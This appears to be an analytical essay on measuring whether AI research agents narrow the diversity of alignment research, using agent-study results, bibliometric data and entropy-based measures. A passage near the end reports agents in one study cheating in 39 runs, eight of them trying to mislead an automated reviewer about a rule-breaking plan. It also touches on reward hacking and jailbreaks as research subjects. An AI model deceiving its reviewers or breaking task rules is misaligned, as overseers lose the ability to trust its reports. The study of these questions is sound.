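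Chen and colleagues also labelled the methods by family. A Claude agent had read the literature and drawn up seven to ten families for each failure. The entropy across families stayed around half its maximum and drifted down slightly. Most runs settled on one mechanism partway through, while the runs on privacy, hallucination and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) kept exploring. But all 44 methods for reward hacking used the same main training method, so that run's entropy is zero by training method and much higher by family.

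Across the ten failures, how broadly the agents explored did not correlate with how well they scored, so there was no sign that converging hurt the score. On average, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run, which Chen and colleagues read as evidence that the exploratory phase is the productive one. However, easy gains come first in almost any search, so the best score would probably level off even if the agents never converged.

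Giving agents different starting ideas did not keep their methods diverse in this study. On jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers), Chen and colleagues ran seven teams with no human idea to start from, seven whose agents all started from the same human idea, and seven whose agents each started from a different one. Teams with five different ideas began at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5, but this difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, an effective number of 1.3 families out of eight. The teams with no human idea had the highest average score, though the differences were within the margin of error.

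This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' result. This may be because Chen and colleagues told agents to test the human idea first but to leave it if something else clearly did better. The measures also differ, since Wen and colleagues compared what agents were doing at the same moment, while Chen and colleagues calculated entropy over eleven successive methods. Whatever the reason, a laboratory cannot assume that different starting points will keep its agents varied.

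Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of removing shared resources that might cause convergence. On sycophancy, agents that could not read the forum closed 17.1% of the gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 23.3% for agents that could. Removing the shared literature review lowered the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from one run, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that what makes agents think alike may also make them more effective.

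### Thirty ideas from researchers

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in technical AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is inflated because it was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

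The human ideas were somewhat more novel than the agents', according to ratings by three Claude models with web search. The models scored each idea from 1 to 100 on how much it differed from the literature and on how surprising it was. Human ideas averaged 45 for difference and 42 for surprise. A random sample of the agents' ideas averaged 37 and 33, and the agents' seven winning methods averaged 42 and 36.

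These ratings don't show whether the researchers' ideas were more varied as a group. To find out, someone could sort the human and agent ideas into the same families and compare equal numbers from each. For example, the seven human ideas on jailbreaks could be compared with many random draws of seven agent ideas. This comparison isn't possible for power seeking, which has only one human idea.

The human ideas are also an imperfect stand-in for research without AI, since participants could use AI assistants to find papers and write up their proposals. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both worked mainly by training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question. The participants and the agents had probably learned this approach from the same papers.

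### How alignment research was already changing

Any test for narrowing also has to account for changes that began before AI agents started proposing research ideas. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which argues that AI safety neglects racial harm, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. The model identified 2,182 safety papers and sorted them into subfields.

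| Subfields | Share of safety papers, 2020 | Share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| Robustness and defence, capability control, and threat modelling, combined | 18% | 60% |
| Agent foundations (theory of goal-directed systems) | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| All safety papers (number) | 34 | 1,282 |

The early shares are based on very few papers. Agent foundations had six papers at these conferences in 2020 and about eight in 2025, so its share fell because the rest of the field grew. If the 34 papers of 2020 were a random sample, the true share of agent foundations that year could have been between about 8% and 34%. Even 8% is far above the 0.6% share in 2025, so the share did fall, though the size of the fall is uncertain.

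Silva links the shift to the arrival of large language models, which drew researchers towards attacking and constraining chatbots. The shift was well under way before agents could run research projects, so an analyst who compared 2020 with 2026 and attributed the difference to AI assistance would be wrong about much of it.

Conference papers are also an incomplete record. Silva's collection excludes workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. It contains only two papers on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they might be untrustworthy. Silva takes the scarcity of work on catastrophic risks as a sign of the field's narrow agenda, but some of that work may appear elsewhere. Wen and colleagues' study, for example, came out on a company blog.

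The result also depends on how the field is defined. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, classified papers from many of the same conferences using a broader definition that includes robustness and explainability. When Silva matched the two collections, only 27.3% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller classified as safety met the narrower definition. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, explain why such differences are hard to settle by distinguishing three goals that researchers call alignment: making AI do its tasks reliably, avoiding harm to society, and preventing AI systems from taking control.

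Roytburg and Miller also measured how separate safety research is from AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. In a co-authorship network built from 6,442 papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. Jha and colleagues describe this as a pattern of citations, but Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship because citations are a noisy sign of engagement. The chance of reaching an ethics author from a safety author within five collaborations was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random.

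This kind of separation is not narrowing, since two groups that rarely work together may pursue more approaches than one group that shares every idea. But it matters when choosing a corpus, because a collection that covers only one camp would miss approaches pursued only in the other.

### Coarse and fine labels

Even with a settled corpus, the choice of labels can reverse the conclusion. Suppose 100 alignment projects are split 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four agendas, and a few years later another 100 are split 70, 20, 10 and 0. The effective number of agendas falls from 3.6 to 2.2. But suppose the leading agenda's projects were split evenly between two methods in the first period and among seven in the second. If the analyst counts those methods separately and leaves the other agendas whole, the effective number rises from 4.7 to 8.7.

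Both results are correct, because entropy splits into two parts:

entropy of fine labels = entropy of agendas + average entropy of methods within each agenda

The average weights each agenda by its share of projects. The fine entropy is 1.85 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.25 bits before the change and 1.16 + 0.7 × 2.81 = 3.12 bits after it. Diversity between agendas fell by 0.69 bits, while diversity within them rose by 1.57 bits. Reporting the two parts separately avoids having to give a single answer to whether diversity rose or fell.

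Which part matters more depends on whether the methods would fail together. If all seven methods assume that a model's internal activity reveals its intentions, and that assumption is wrong, 70% of the field's projects fail at once. The risk would be much lower if the methods relied on unrelated assumptions. Coarse labels would therefore be more useful if they grouped projects by the assumptions they depend on, and these groups may not match the usual research agendas.

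Silva's figures show the same reversal with real data. If attacks, training and evaluations, the three subfields that grew fastest, count as one category, and oversight and governance as another, the effective number of categories falls from 3.2 in 2020 to 2.4 in 2025. If the three stay separate, the number rises from at most 3.8 in 2020 to about 4.6 in 2025, assuming the split among them in 2025 was the same as over the whole period. The field therefore appears to narrow under the first grouping and broaden under the second.

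Labelling errors can also make a real change look smaller. If a classifier gave 20% of projects a random label, the fall from 3.6 to 2.2 agendas would look like a fall from 3.7 to 2.8, because some projects would be wrongly assigned to agendas that researchers have abandoned.

### How each measure would perform

Measures that need only text or labels can be used earliest, because a laboratory can score its agents' proposals on the day they appear. In the August study, agents had to write a short paper about each method before training, with fixed sections and at least five references. These papers cover methods that failed as well as those that succeeded, and their common format reduces differences in style. But the shared template would also make their embeddings more similar, so an analyst should compare only the sections on the method and the data.

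Public sources would miss most of this material. The agents in that one study tried 1,601 methods, more than the 1,282 safety papers that Silva counted at ten conferences in 2025. Public data also arrive late, and Silva had to leave out 2026 because several conferences had not yet published their papers. Forum posts appear sooner, but only scores based on text or labels can readily include them. Scores based on references and citations mostly cannot.

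| Measure | Earliest signal | Coverage | Possible false alarm | Narrowing it could miss | Way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from earlier work | Same day | Any text | The reference pool grows | Every agent proposes the same new idea | Use unfamiliar wording |
| Average pairwise distance, Vendi score | Same day, for a batch | Any text | AI editing makes styles alike | Variety in topics hides one shared method | Vary the wording |
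| Duplicate rate | Same day, for a batch | Any text | The batch gets larger | Variants that stay below the threshold | Reword copies |
| Entropy of method labels | Same day, for a batch | Any project with a clear description | Fewer projects, or new methods filed under "other" | Different methods that share an assumption | Describe one method in several ways |
| Expert novelty ratings | Weeks | Whatever experts may read | Raters become harder to impress | Each rater sees only one copy | Submit only the best ideas |
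| Expert sorting of a set | Weeks | Whatever experts may read | Later experts sort less finely | Approaches that no expert thinks of | Choose a varied sample |
| Unusual reference pairs | On publication | Work with formal references | Assistants recommend the same standard papers | One method spreads to many subjects | Add distant references |
| Concentration of citations | Two or more years | Indexed papers | Newer papers have fewer citations | Near-copies share citations equally | Trade citations |
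| Disruption index | About five years | Indexed papers with references | Reference lists get longer | Everyone adopts one new method | Omit a famous source |

A novelty score for single ideas cannot detect narrowing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, makes the same point. Chen and colleagues ran two extra searches in which an agent could train a method only if a Claude judge rated it surprising enough. The winning method's surprise score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. But agents could resubmit as often as they liked, so the filter also rewarded finding whatever the judge considered surprising, and it did not stop several agents from proposing the same surprising method.

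Entropy is better suited to the question, but a single dip is weak evidence of lasting narrowing. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) tracked agents through 10,000 machine-learning experiments. It reports that the entropy of the settings they tried fell from about 2.8 after 400 experiments to 0.8 after 800, when the agents had converged on one model design. By about 1,800 experiments it had risen to 3.8. The system reserved part of its budget for variety, so the recovery was not spontaneous. An alarm at experiment 800 would have correctly detected that the agents had narrowed their search at that point, but it would have been misleading about the run as a whole.

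Rewarding a laboratory for a high diversity score will probably change how it describes its research before it changes the research itself. In the August study, a monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 runs. In eight of those 39, an agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. Nobody was rewarding the agents for appearing diverse. If someone were, labels taken from the agents' own summaries would become less reliable, and the analyst would need to label the code as well.

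### A workable design

A monitoring programme could start with a written definition of alignment research and a fixed list of sources, such as conference papers, preprints, forum posts and project logs that laboratories agree to share. It should track each source separately, because otherwise the field would appear to change when a laboratory started sharing its logs. It should count projects rather than methods, because a single automated study could include more methods than a year of conference papers. A preprint and its conference version would count as one project.

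Each project needs coarse labels for shared assumptions and fine labels for methods. Arb Research, which publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety, provides a spreadsheet of research agendas and papers that could serve as a starting list. The labellers should not know when a project took place or whether AI helped with it. When a new method requires a change to the list of labels, they should relabel the older projects too. Otherwise, the field could seem to have broadened only because the list grew. Each comparison should use random samples of equal size.

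A baseline from before AI agents needs to cover several years, because the field was already changing quickly. For example, the analyst could fit the trend in diversity from 2020 to 2024 and check whether diversity in later years falls below it. The early part of that trend would be unstable, because Silva's conferences had only 34 safety papers in 2020 and 160 in 2023. Adding preprints and forum posts would enlarge the sample.

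The programme also needs a comparison group that uses less AI. Groups that use different AI systems are a poor substitute, because the systems tend to suggest similar ideas. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) had language models from four companies propose extensions to published papers. For one collection of papers, ten hypotheses from ten different models had an effective number of 3.6, compared with 2.9 for ten hypotheses from one model. In Tang and Yang's comparison, the average distance between ideas from different language models was 0.570, which closed only about a third of the gap between AI ideas and human papers.

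People who avoid AI tools probably differ from those who use them in age, subject and taste. A laboratory could get a cleaner comparison by randomly choosing which teams settle on a project before consulting an AI system. Both groups could then use AI to carry out the work. If the projects of the teams that consulted AI before choosing covered fewer agendas, the difference would come from the AI's suggestions, not from who chooses to use AI. The teams would still talk to one another, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

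Before relying on any measure, the analyst should narrow a corpus artificially and check whether the score falls. Suppose a corpus has 100 projects a year, split 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four agendas. Replacing a random 10% of them with projects from the leading agenda lowers the effective number of agendas from 3.6 to 3.4, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Replacing 30% lowers it to 3.0, and the fall in entropy is about twice its standard error. Detecting the 10% change equally well would take roughly 900 projects a year. Labelling errors would make both changes harder to detect. A young field may therefore lose much of its variety before any annual statistic can show it.

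The test should use several kinds of planted changes. Reworded copies of one project should lower the score, and so should a set of different methods that all depend on the same assumption. Rewriting all the projects in a single style should not change the score.

If the score falls in the AI-assisted group but not in the comparison group, and stays down for more than one period, experts should check which approaches have disappeared. They would compare the field's projects with a list of expected approaches drawn up in advance. For each missing approach, they would ask whether researchers had tried it and found that it worked poorly, or whether something else had kept them from trying it. Reinforcement learning was almost absent from the August study because of a 30-minute limit, and Wen and colleagues suspect that some directions failed in their study only because the models were small.

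The experts' explanations would still be guesses for approaches that nobody had properly tried. The programme could set aside part of its budget to test a few of these approaches, chosen at random from the list of gaps, with as much computing and tuning as the dominant method received.
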